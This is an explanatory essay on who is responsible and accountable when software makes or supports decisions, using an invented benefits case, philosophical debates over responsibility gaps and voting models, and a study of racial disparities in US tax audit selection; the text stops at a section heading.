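# Automated decisions in tax, medicine, news and driving: human agency and accountability

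## What agency, responsibility and accountability mean when a decision is automated

An automated decision is a choice that software makes in a person's place, or helps a person to make. Tax authorities use software to select returns for audit, hospitals use it to read scans, social media companies use it to order the news, and carmakers sell cars that steer themselves. People used to do all of this work, and when it went wrong there was usually somebody to ask about it. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration have argued for decades over whether there still is somebody to ask, and who that is. Computers now make many management decisions. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which warned that a computer must never make such a decision, because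 "a computer can never be held accountable".

An invented case will help explain these terms. A couple with two daughters receive a monthly child payment. Every night the benefits agency runs a program that compares its claimants with a national register of addresses. One night the program matches the older girl to the record of another girl with the same name and date of birth, who lives three hundred miles away, and puts the family on a list. The next morning an official opens the list, sees a name and the word "mismatch", and clicks to confirm, as he does for about two hundred families a day. The payment stops. The agency writes to the parents, giving them thirty days to prove that their daughter lives with them, and they miss the rent before the thirty days are up.

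### Whose agency is at stake

*Agency* is the capacity to choose and act for one's own reasons, with some power over the result. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a book chapter on algorithmic systems, divides it into practical agency (deciding, planning and carrying out plans) and cognitive agency (the control people have over their beliefs and values by thinking them over). The division is useful because software can make a decision for someone, or leave the decision to them while supplying everything they believe about it.

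The official who used to decide is now roughly in that position. Ten years earlier he would have opened the file and perhaps rung the school. He still clicks, but he has no view of his own about where the girl lives. A doctor whose software has already marked the scan, an editor who has handed the front page to a ranking program and a driver whose car is steering itself are in similar positions. The pressure to accept a system's answer can be strong even for people with good evidence of their own. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Noorman, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) describes how the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because their captains thought the cruiser's automated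 Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they themselves lacked.

The people who design and deploy the system gain much of the power that the official loses. Someone chose to match on name and birth date alone, and someone chose to stop payments before making enquiries. Each of those choices settles thousands of cases at once. Noorman points out that designers fix in advance how decisions will go and rarely see the people affected, sometimes years later, by those decisions. She adds that people often use a technology in ways its designers did not foresee. A contractor might have built the address match to tidy up the register, and the agency might then have used it to cut off payments, so it helps to consider the designer's responsibility and the deployer's separately.

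The decision also damages the family's power to plan their own lives, which a discussion of agency can easily overlook because the family decide nothing in the story. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* has two examples of voters that fit their situation fairly well. A woman who may vote only with her husband's permission is unfree even if he gives it, because he could have refused. A wheelchair user whose polling station has stairs and no ramp has a right to vote but cannot use it. Benefit claimants can be in both positions at once. Their income depends on someone else's discretion, and they may be unable to use their right of appeal because nobody answers the telephone.

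### What the software does

If the official has to click to confirm the match, the system counts as *decision support*, meaning software that advises a person who formally makes the decision. Without the click, the decision is fully automated. But an official who confirms two hundred matches a day and has never refused one decides little in practice, so an outsider can learn more from how often people overrule the software than from a job description.

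The software's criteria may be written by a person or learned from data. The address match follows a written rule that flags a claim when the name and birth date match but the address differs. Anyone with access can read that rule, notice that it will confuse two girls who share a name, and correct it. The agency could instead have trained a model on old fraud cases to give every family a risk score. Such systems extract patterns from data, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that the programmers themselves do not really know which patterns the system has used. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems under-specified because they reach a goal without explicit instructions for reaching it, which makes their outputs more uncertain than those of ordinary software.

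These distinctions are independent of each other. A learned score may only advise, while a crude rule may stop payments without human review. Even a two-line rule is as opaque to the parents as a neural network if the agency keeps it secret. The difference is that someone at the agency could explain the rule if a court or a minister insisted.

### Control and knowledge

A person is *morally responsible* for something, such as the missed rent, if others can fairly blame or praise them for it, or ask them to answer for it. Philosophers often give two conditions for this. Under the *control condition*, the person must have had enough power over what happened. Under the *knowledge condition*, they must have known, or should have known, what they were bringing about. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this pairing back at least to Aristotle, in the form of a capacity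 to grasp the considerations that bear on one's action and a capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), illustrates both conditions with a Ming vase that a visitor knocks over in your hall. If a running child shoved the visitor into it, the visitor lacked control. If you had just put the vase behind the door that the visitor opened, the visitor lacked knowledge. Either way, the visitor helped to break the vase but is not to blame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the corresponding point about criminal law in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*. He wrote that advanced legal systems recognise excusing conditions, such as unconsciousness or a mistake about the physical consequences of one's movements, that remove liability to punishment, at least for serious crimes.

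Noorman counts three conditions because she separates causal influence over the outcome from the freedom to choose one's action. Control in the broad sense covers both, but the distinction is useful in workplaces. For example, an official whose manager marks him down for every match he refuses has the means to refuse a match but little freedom to do so.

The words "should have known" cause most of the difficulty. The official did not know that the girl in the register was a stranger. He should have found out if he had five minutes and a telephone, but probably could not have if he had only ten seconds and one word on a screen. In that case, the same question applies to whoever gave him so little time. American judges have been in a similar position when using risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. Noorman describes a 2016 investigation which found that they did not fully understand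 how the scores were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The judges still had formal control over the sentence but had lost some of the knowledge that should accompany that control.

Control can also weaken when too many people share it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients during a two-year period in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she had got used to ignoring them. Other contributing factors were software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person. Noorman treats this as a classic example of the problem of many hands,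 the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. She adds that responsibility does not disappear in such cases, since many of those involved could have acted differently. For machines that learn, some philosophers go further and describe a responsibility gap, in which someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

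### Hart's drunken captain

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". Hart made up a story to show its different meanings, and Boxer reprints and annotates the story in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. In the story, a ship's captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, the courts found him criminally and civilly responsible, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

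His responsibility for passengers and crew is *role responsibility*, the duties that come with a position, and he had it before the ship left port. The official has it too, if his job is to check matches. Porter and colleagues propose that a reasonable duty of this kind is clear, suits the context, can be performed with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A duty to check two hundred matches a day looks doubtful for the same reason.

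When the captain points at the storms, he is talking about *causal responsibility*, which weather and software can have as well as people. Porter and colleagues suggest a test for it from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the benefit case, the false match, the click and the policy of stopping payment before asking for proof were together enough to cut the family off, but any two of them without the third would not have been. Each is therefore a cause, and none is the only one. An agency that blames a computer error may be telling the truth, but this doesn't establish who was at fault.

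The captain is morally responsible, in the sense already defined, and the storms could not be. Hart noticed that English marks this difference by tense. Saying that a living person *was* responsible for a loss means that he caused it, while saying that he *is* responsible means that he is liable for it. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems, like the storms, cannot be morally responsible, because the systems cannot choose not to act as they do. They acknowledge that other philosophers instead cite a lack of sentience, consciousness or understanding. They think institutions can be morally responsible through their individual members, so on their view the parents can blame the agency as well as the official.

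The courts imposed *legal responsibility* on the captain. This usually leads to *liability*, a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, which can exist without moral fault. Duff gives the example of a British drugs law of 1964 under which a person whose packet held a prohibited drug was guilty of possession even if they reasonably believed it held baking powder. He thinks this unjust, because a conviction condemns the person as a wrongdoer. His objection applies with much less force to compensation than to punishment, because an order that the agency repay the family and cover their costs need not condemn anyone.

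(Hart had a further category, capacity responsibility, which is what the doctors were assessing: whether the captain had the ordinary powers of understanding and self-control. For officials, doctors and drivers it is rarely in dispute.)

### Answering to someone

The parents can fairly expect an explanation before anyone settles blame. *Answerability* means that others can fairly demand that you explain and justify your conduct, whether or not you are to blame. In Duff's example, a man admits that he drove into your parked car. You would expect him to tell you how it happened before you blamed him. He might have swerved to avoid a small boy, which would justify what he did, or the steering might have failed in a car he maintained conscientiously, which would excuse it. If he never had the car checked, he loses that excuse, and you can blame him for the neglect.

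Duff observes that in ordinary morality we owe such answers even for pure accidents, and that criminal law sometimes works the same way. When Parliament replaced the 1964 drugs act in 1971, it made an accused person answer for possession alone, but let him escape conviction by proving that he neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, what he was carrying. By that standard, the agency owes the parents an explanation even if everyone there behaved impeccably. In the story, the agency instead demands an explanation from the parents, who have thirty days to account for an unexplained mismatch.

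*Accountability* is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. This definition follows Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on European government. He includes consequences because the possibility of them distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. They can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only publish criticism may still get results if parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Transparency alone is not enough under this definition. The agency could put its matching code on a public website and still be accountable to nobody, since no particular body would have to examine it.

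An organisation can also be accountable to one group and not to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows an example from Grant and Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The invented agency could likewise report its savings to the minister every quarter and pass every audit while the parents wait on the telephone. Lechterman holds that people who suffer adverse treatment from AI have a right to demand an account and seek redress. He also holds that accountability can check conduct against standards but cannot supply the standards. An auditor could therefore establish that the agency followed its policy of stopping payments first, but not whether that policy was decent.

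Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires moral responsibility. According to Lechterman, Nissenbaum holds that one can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology has done without being responsible for it. Her view suits institutions better, because it lets a parliament question a minister about a program the minister had never heard of. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives another reason to distinguish the two: organisations can get morally important benefits from rule-governed accountability that everyday praise and blame cannot provide.

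### Four questions to ask of a case

Together these distinctions yield four questions that apply equally to a tax audit, a diagnosis, a news feed or a car crash.

1. *Who could have changed the outcome?* This is the control condition, and it covers the people who set up the system as well as whoever was at the screen or the wheel.
2. *Who knew enough to change it?* People who should have known count too, including those who arranged not to find out.
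3. *Who had to answer for it?* The thing to look for is an actual forum with actual powers, and the person or institution that had to appear before it.
4. *What could the affected person do about it?* A right of appeal counts for little if it takes longer than the rent does to fall due.

The first three questions may have different people as their answers. Suppose a manager at the benefits agency chose the matching rule, and a programmer saw in testing that it confused people with the same name but told nobody senior enough to act. The manager could have changed the outcome, and the programmer had the knowledge needed to do so. The parents shout at the official because his name is at the bottom of the letter. They can send in a note from the school and wait.

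## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible, and the replies

At the invented benefits agency, many people could be blamed. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) considered cases where everyone has taken proper care but a machine still does harm because of something it learned after leaving the factory. He concluded that nobody is responsible for such harm, and philosophers have argued about that conclusion ever since.

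### From "could not predict it" to "not responsible for it"

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer gives the buyer control along with a manual describing what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Occasionally no one is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, no one is at fault, and society bears the cost. He thinks learning machines will make such cases common.

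1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine someone usually has that control: the operator while it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour after it has left the manufacturer.
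4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or prevent a particular thing it does.
5. So neither of them is responsible for that particular thing.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
7. So there will be more and more harms for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting worth a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings to suit the building. Even a mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum would not help the executive, because the system learns by trial and error and must make some errors on the way.

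Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsied cells, meant for places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms. When a healthy patient gets a cancer diagnosis, Matthias says, the programmer is not responsible, because he did the best he could. An expert could not check every result either, since the clinic needs the machine only because it has no expert.

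The disputed step is from 4 to 5, which Matthias makes within a single sentence in the lift example. It needs the extra assumption that a person must be able to foresee the particular event, not merely that events of that kind will happen. The lung-cancer example casts doubt on this assumption. The programmer could not have named the patients who would get false diagnoses, but he knew there would be some because he had deliberately skewed the errors in that direction. Matthias partly recognises the difficulty, allowing in a note that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". In another note he dismisses statistical prediction, arguing that knowing how 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors.

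The argument also covers fewer machines than its conclusion suggests. Matthias says that engineers can test a trained neural network from the outside, although they cannot read what it has stored. They cannot fully check a network that continues to learn in use, because it keeps changing. A scan reader that its maker trains, tests and then leaves unchanged is closer to an ordinary machine, and the agency's address match is an ordinary machine because it follows a written rule.

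Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). As Oimann and Tollon recount in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), he argued that programmers can neither predict nor control a weapon that learns from its surroundings, that its commanders no longer determine its targets, and that the machine lacks the inner states a responsible agent needs. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Sparrow thought the gap serious enough to justify banning such machines.

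### Tracing the harm to the decision to deploy

We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he had no control over the car at that moment, because he controlled the decision to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing*, which means grounding responsibility for a later outcome in an earlier choice. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) describes how critics of the responsibility gap use this comparison. For a learning machine, the earlier choice is usually the decision to put it into use.

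*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, compares a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure a few minutes into a journey and badly injures a cyclist. The driver did not know that a seizure was coming, but she knew the risk, weighed it against her wish to drive, and got in. Similarly, the commander and the car owner do not know where or when an accident will happen, but they know what sorts of accident can happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues along similar lines, according to Oimann and Tollon, that a commander may have control over the risk of a harm without having control over the harm itself.

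Under tracing, someone who knowingly ran a risk can still be responsible for a machine's act that they could not predict. The comparison with drunk driving is limited, however, because driving drunk is wrong in itself, while a rural clinic that installs the lung-cancer program may have made the right decision. In that case, the person who chose the risk may owe the misdiagnosed patient an explanation and payment of her costs, but did nothing blameworthy.

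Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how broadly it is described. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Nobody foresaw the galloping, but anyone could have foreseen that a moving robot might hit a child. If the description is as broad as "something may go wrong", any harm a machine causes counts as foreseen. The handbook chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable, but does not settle how specific the foresight has to be.

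Tracing responsibility to a decision also requires choosing whose decision. The chapter names the user as the most obvious culprit, which is plausible for a commander but rather harsh on a car's occupant, who cannot test the software. The occupant risks becoming what some writers call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he barely controlled. The chapter accepts that relying on a machine's information can reduce responsibility. For example, a soldier who orders a drone to fire after a manufacturing defect has led it to the wrong man is less responsible than one who shoots the wrong man with his own pistol.

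Munch and colleagues object that if the people who choose a system were always fully responsible for its decisions, it would be puzzling that so many philosophers believe in responsibility gaps. The popularity of that belief is weak evidence that it is true. Munch and colleagues grant that a government which installs such a system is at least partly responsible for what the system does.

### Tigard's denial that technology makes the difference

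Matthias and Sparrow first ask whether a person had the right capacities, such as control and foresight, and only then whether we may blame them. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson had taken the opposite order, arguing that our practices of resenting, thanking and blaming one another determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon place Daniel Tigard in this tradition. Tigard holds that these practices are flexible and already cover an immense range of individuals and relationships. For example, we blame some people and ask others only for an explanation. He concludes that responsibility is not a single thing that a new machine could remove, and that there is no responsibility gap specific to technology.

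The standard objection to such views is that a practice can be mistaken. If most people started blaming small children for their actions, the children would not become blameworthy. A follower of Strawson can answer that blame must also be fitting, but then has to explain what makes it fitting, and that seems hard to do without mentioning control and knowledge again.

Oimann and Tollon found no author who both sides with Strawson on this point and believes in responsibility gaps. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what responsibility is, and knowing more about machines would not settle it. Tigard's view is also more convincing over decades than over weeks. Courts may well work out eventually whom to question about a new kind of software, but the couple whose child payment has just stopped need someone to ask now.

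### Kiener's claim that too many people are answerable

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is a surplus of responsibility. On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener takes as his model Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Like every driver, he had a duty to guard against hitting people, and he hit someone. The parents can therefore demand an answer from him, even if he can only say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. If he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent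 who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

Suppose Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it, as must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. But Kiener excludes causes that never took effect. If a fault in Carol's backup system would have crashed the car but Dan's settings crashed it first, only Dan must answer.

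How far this answers Matthias depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Matthias wrote that a responsible person is one who should be able to explain herself *or* one who is fit for reactions such as resentment and praise, and he required control for both. Kiener drops that requirement for explanations but does not challenge it for blame, so a gap in blame could remain. He asks what blame would still be needed for once everyone harmed could get an answer, although he accepts that the answers may reveal faults that deserve blame. Victims might reply that many sincere explanations are a poor substitute for one person who has to put things right. David Shoemaker also rejects Kiener's starting point. He holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement.

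Kiener admits that an abundance of responsible people creates a dilemma, because nobody can question everyone who contributed, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can escape it by *taking* responsibility, since someone who steps forward gives others permission to hold them to account. In a large organisation, however, the person who steps forward may be the one least able to refuse.

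### Three votes for a harmful option

Kiener's surplus resembles the problem of many hands, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Complete knowledge of the events would have shown who was responsible for what, whereas in a true gap even complete knowledge would not identify anyone responsible.

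A case can look like either of the two, depending on the test one applies. Suppose three managers vote on whether to adopt a program that will wrongly stop people's payments. A majority is enough, and all three vote yes.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, start from Harry Frankfurt's formulation that a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise. On their strict reading, the person must have had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If three managers all vote for a program that needs two yes votes, none of them had such an action, because the other two could pass it without her, so nobody is responsible under this test. A weaker test, which holds the other votes as they were cast, gives the same result, because changing one vote only turns 3–0 into 2–1 and the program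 still goes ahead.

A veto changes this, because a manager who has one could have stopped the program alone. If all three managers have a veto, all three are responsible, and if only the chair has one, only the chair is. Jiang and Naumov describe the reverse arrangement in American clemency cases, where in many states a board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner on death row. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible. This holds even if they decide one after the other.

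Vetoes can also create a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of a nuclear launch that needs a president's authorisation and a key turned by each officer. Any of them can prevent the launch, but none can bring it about alone, so by the strict test nobody is responsible if it doesn't happen. An agency that required three signatures to *restore* a family's payment would create the same kind of gap in responsibility for the delay.

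A test of contribution gives a different result for the original vote. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) takes the legal test of causation that Porter and colleagues use and applies it to single decisions. Under this test, a decision contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for that outcome. Any two yes votes were enough to pass the proposal and one alone was not, so each of the three managers contributed. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) finds the plain version of this test defective and adds the condition that the alternative choice must not have contributed in the same way. The managers still meet that condition, since a no vote cannot help a proposal to pass.

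In *Responsibility and blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern measure a person's contribution as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's choice decisive. In the 3–0 vote, one colleague would have to switch, so N is 1 and each manager scores 1/2.

| Rule and vote | Could have prevented it alone, whatever the others did | Contributed | Degree for each yes voter |
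|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 3–0 | Nobody | All three | 1/2 |
| Majority, 2–1 | Nobody | The two who voted yes | 1 |
| Anyone can veto, 3–0 | All three | All three | 1 |
| Only the chair can veto, 3–0 | The chair | All three | Chair 1, others 1/2 |

These numbers can add up to more than one, so they are not shares of a whole, and Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), they do qualitatively match how people assign responsibility. But with a vote of 1001–0 each voter's degree of responsibility falls to 1/501, which has the awkward consequence that a manager could become less responsible by recruiting more supporters. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people join in.

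If the managers vote aloud in turn, nobody is responsible for a 3–0 result under the strict test, because the matter is already settled when the third manager votes. But each of the first two could have voted no, and any harmful result would then have depended on the last vote. By the definition in Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), those two would be second-order responsible, which means responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. The paper proves that when a fixed number of people each act once, in a known order, someone is always responsible at some such level.

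In *The Accountability Horizon*, a 2026 preprint, Tibebu and Shemtaga make a much more pessimistic formal claim. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. Above a certain level of machine autonomy, they argue, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions together: it must follow causal contribution, stay within what each person could predict, give at least one person a non-trivial amount, and allocate all of the responsibility. Sceptics about responsibility gaps can accept the proof but reject two of its conditions. The limit on prediction is close to Matthias's disputed step, stated as an axiom, and the demand to allocate everything assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided.

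### The organisation as the responsible party

No manager could have stopped the program alone, but any two could have. Jiang and Naumov note that the standard approach to group responsibility is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In the 3–0 vote, there are three such pairs and no basis for choosing among them.

One might instead hold the organisation itself responsible, as a *group agent* with decisions of its own. One reason is that an organisation can make a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three managers judge the program on accuracy, legality and cost, and each thinks it fails on a different criterion, so all three would reject it. But two of the three think it passes on each criterion, so if the agency follows the majority on each one, it adopts the program. This is a version of what Christian List calls the discursive dilemma, and it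 makes it difficult to blame any individual for the decision.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group agent can bear the blame. List, whom Munch and colleagues quote, wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Himmelreich, whom they also quote, argues that group agents, like computer programs, can decide and act but cannot be responsible. If he is right, blaming the agency only moves the responsibility gap from the software to the institution. Porter and colleagues would avoid this by making institutions responsible through their individual members, but in the discursive dilemma the members' own judgements do not match the result.

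The practical case for holding organisations responsible is easier to make. An agency can repay a family, change its procedures and remain after the manager has left. But its money may come from taxpayers, and a penalty that doesn't affect the decision-makers gives them little reason to decide differently.

### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but doubts that they are much to worry about. He challenges those who disagree to explain why a machine's autonomy would cancel anyone's responsibility, and why it would be bad if it did. According to Champagne's account of Königs's view, a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. An engineer who neglects to limit the risks of a self-driving car is to blame even if the car is unpredictable. People therefore still have a reason to take care, and the only gaps left involve accidents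 for which no one is to blame.

Champagne answers that the position is incoherent. He argues that saying responsibility is missing already implies that something worth having is missing, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. He adds that no engineer can limit the risks of a machine that makes its own decisions. But he means autonomy resembling free will, and he opens by saying that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. Königs's example of the careless engineer seems more relevant to software that selects tax returns or marks scans. The argument from meaning also shows only that a gap is a problem to some degree, which Königs could concede without weakening his position much.

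*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives Königs some support by asking what holding people responsible is for. If the purpose is prevention, a programmer may be able to correct a faulty system even if there is no one to punish. If the purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity, other practices, such as funerals, can do that too. The prevention argument assumes that the programmer hears about the fault and is willing to fix it. Weak follow-up of accident reports was one of the failures in the Therac-25 case.

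Munch and colleagues go further and argue that there is something good about responsibility gaps, if they exist. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide applications for financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of errors. Every wrongful refusal has a victim, but only those made by human officials may also have a wrongdoer, who can expect guilt and perhaps dismissal. They conclude that the government has a reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

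Munch and colleagues think doing wrong makes a person's life worse even if nobody finds out. Suppose your daughter is in hospital after a fight in which one girl attacked and the other defended herself, and no one will ever learn which was which. You would still hope she was not the attacker. One objection is that automation also deprives officials of credit for the decisions they get right. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing matters more, since most people would rather make two correct hiring decisions than three correct ones and a racist rejection, even if a simple tally scores them equally. Another objection is that replacing doctors for the good of their own moral records would be paternalistic. They answer that this objection may outweigh their reason for automating but does not remove it.

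The benefit Munch and colleagues describe goes to the officials, however, while the applicants suffer just as many errors and lose the person who owed them an apology. Munch and colleagues also acknowledge the worry that people will hide behind a system's decisions, a practice related to what other writers call agency laundering.

### Four kinds of gap

Much of this dispute is easier to follow when we distinguish the kinds of responsibility that may be missing. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps, which Tibebu and Shemtaga list as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

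- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm. This is the gap that worries Matthias, and if victims still want someone punished, John Danaher speaks of a retribution gap.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain their own part in the decision to those it affects. The official who saw only the word "mismatch" is in this position.
- In a *public accountability gap*, a public body cannot give a proper account to citizens or to a forum.
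- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build and run a system do not recognise or take up their duty to prevent harm, like the programmer who told nobody senior about the flaw.

Blame and explanation can be missing separately. The agency's manager may deserve plenty of blame even if the parents still cannot get an explanation. In the rural clinic's case, nobody may have wronged the patient, and the clinic may be able to explain its cancer program fully. Kiener's answerability helps most with missing explanations, while Königs's doubts apply mainly to missing blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is meaningful human control, under which a system should respond to human reasons.

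### What each view leads one to expect

If Matthias is right, an investigator who traces a harm back through the people involved should find that each took reasonable care and had no warning. Such cases should also be more common with systems that keep learning than with fixed rules. A fixed rule that staff had complained about for years would not be an example of his responsibility gap, however hard it was to find someone to blame.

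On the tracing view, there should be a decision that can be dated, such as signing a contract or refusing to switch the system off, made by someone who knew what sort of harm might follow. Tigard would expect courts and inquiries to identify the people responsible using existing concepts, if slowly. Kiener would expect many people to have something to explain, and a forum to question only a few of them. Those who favour group agents would expect organisations to pay or apologise for decisions that cannot fairly be blamed on any member of staff. Applying the voting tests means checking whether the organisation's rules let one person stop the system or required several to act together.

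Königs would expect that when nobody was careless, victims can get redress and engineers can correct the system without anyone taking the blame. Champagne would expect the lack of blame to make further harm more likely. Munch and colleagues' argument is about value, so events can test it only indirectly. But it relies on automation keeping people out of wrongdoing, so it would lose much of its appeal if officials knew that a system was making mistakes and kept it running.

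## How US tax audit selection came to fall more heavily on Black taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, and its audit selection programs do not use it. Yet in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They first circulated the study in January 2023, and by September the IRS had confirmed the general findings.

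### From tax return to audit letter

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. Parents and some other relatives can claim more for a child, but the child must live with them for over half the year, and a tax form is poor evidence of where a child lives.

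In 2014 a program called the Dependent Database picked about three-quarters of the credit claims that the IRS audited. It uses rules, risk scores and outside records, such as birth records and custody rulings, to assess each return, and no examiner reviews the selection. The IRS conducts nearly all audits of these claimants by mail, and in about two-thirds of cases it holds back the refund until the audit ends. Claimants who don't reply in time generally lose the disputed item.

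### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues had about 148 million returns for 2014 and the results of 780,000 audits, but no record of filers' race. They estimated each filer's probability of being Black by using Bayes' rule to combine how common the filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood were among Black Americans and among others. The method assumes that these three characteristics are independent within each racial group, which is probably false, although the results held when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

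They then used the probabilities to estimate audit rates in two ways. The first gives a filer with a 0.7 probability of being Black a weight of 0.7 in the Black audit rate and 0.3 in the non-Black rate. If the IRS audits Black filers more often than non-Black filers with the same names and neighbourhoods, this method understates the gap, because each group's rate includes some filers from the other. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It overstates the gap if filers with a high probability of being Black are also more likely to have another trait that attracts audits, such as low income.

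The researchers checked for both errors by matching about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter files, which include self-reported race. Both errors were in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The first method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second gives a gap of 1.34 points.

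One possible explanation is that Black taxpayers simply claim the credit more often, since the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. But on the researchers' main calculation this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Around 70% comes from unequal audit rates among the claimants themselves: by the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of the others. (Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%.)

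### Two targets, four taxpayers

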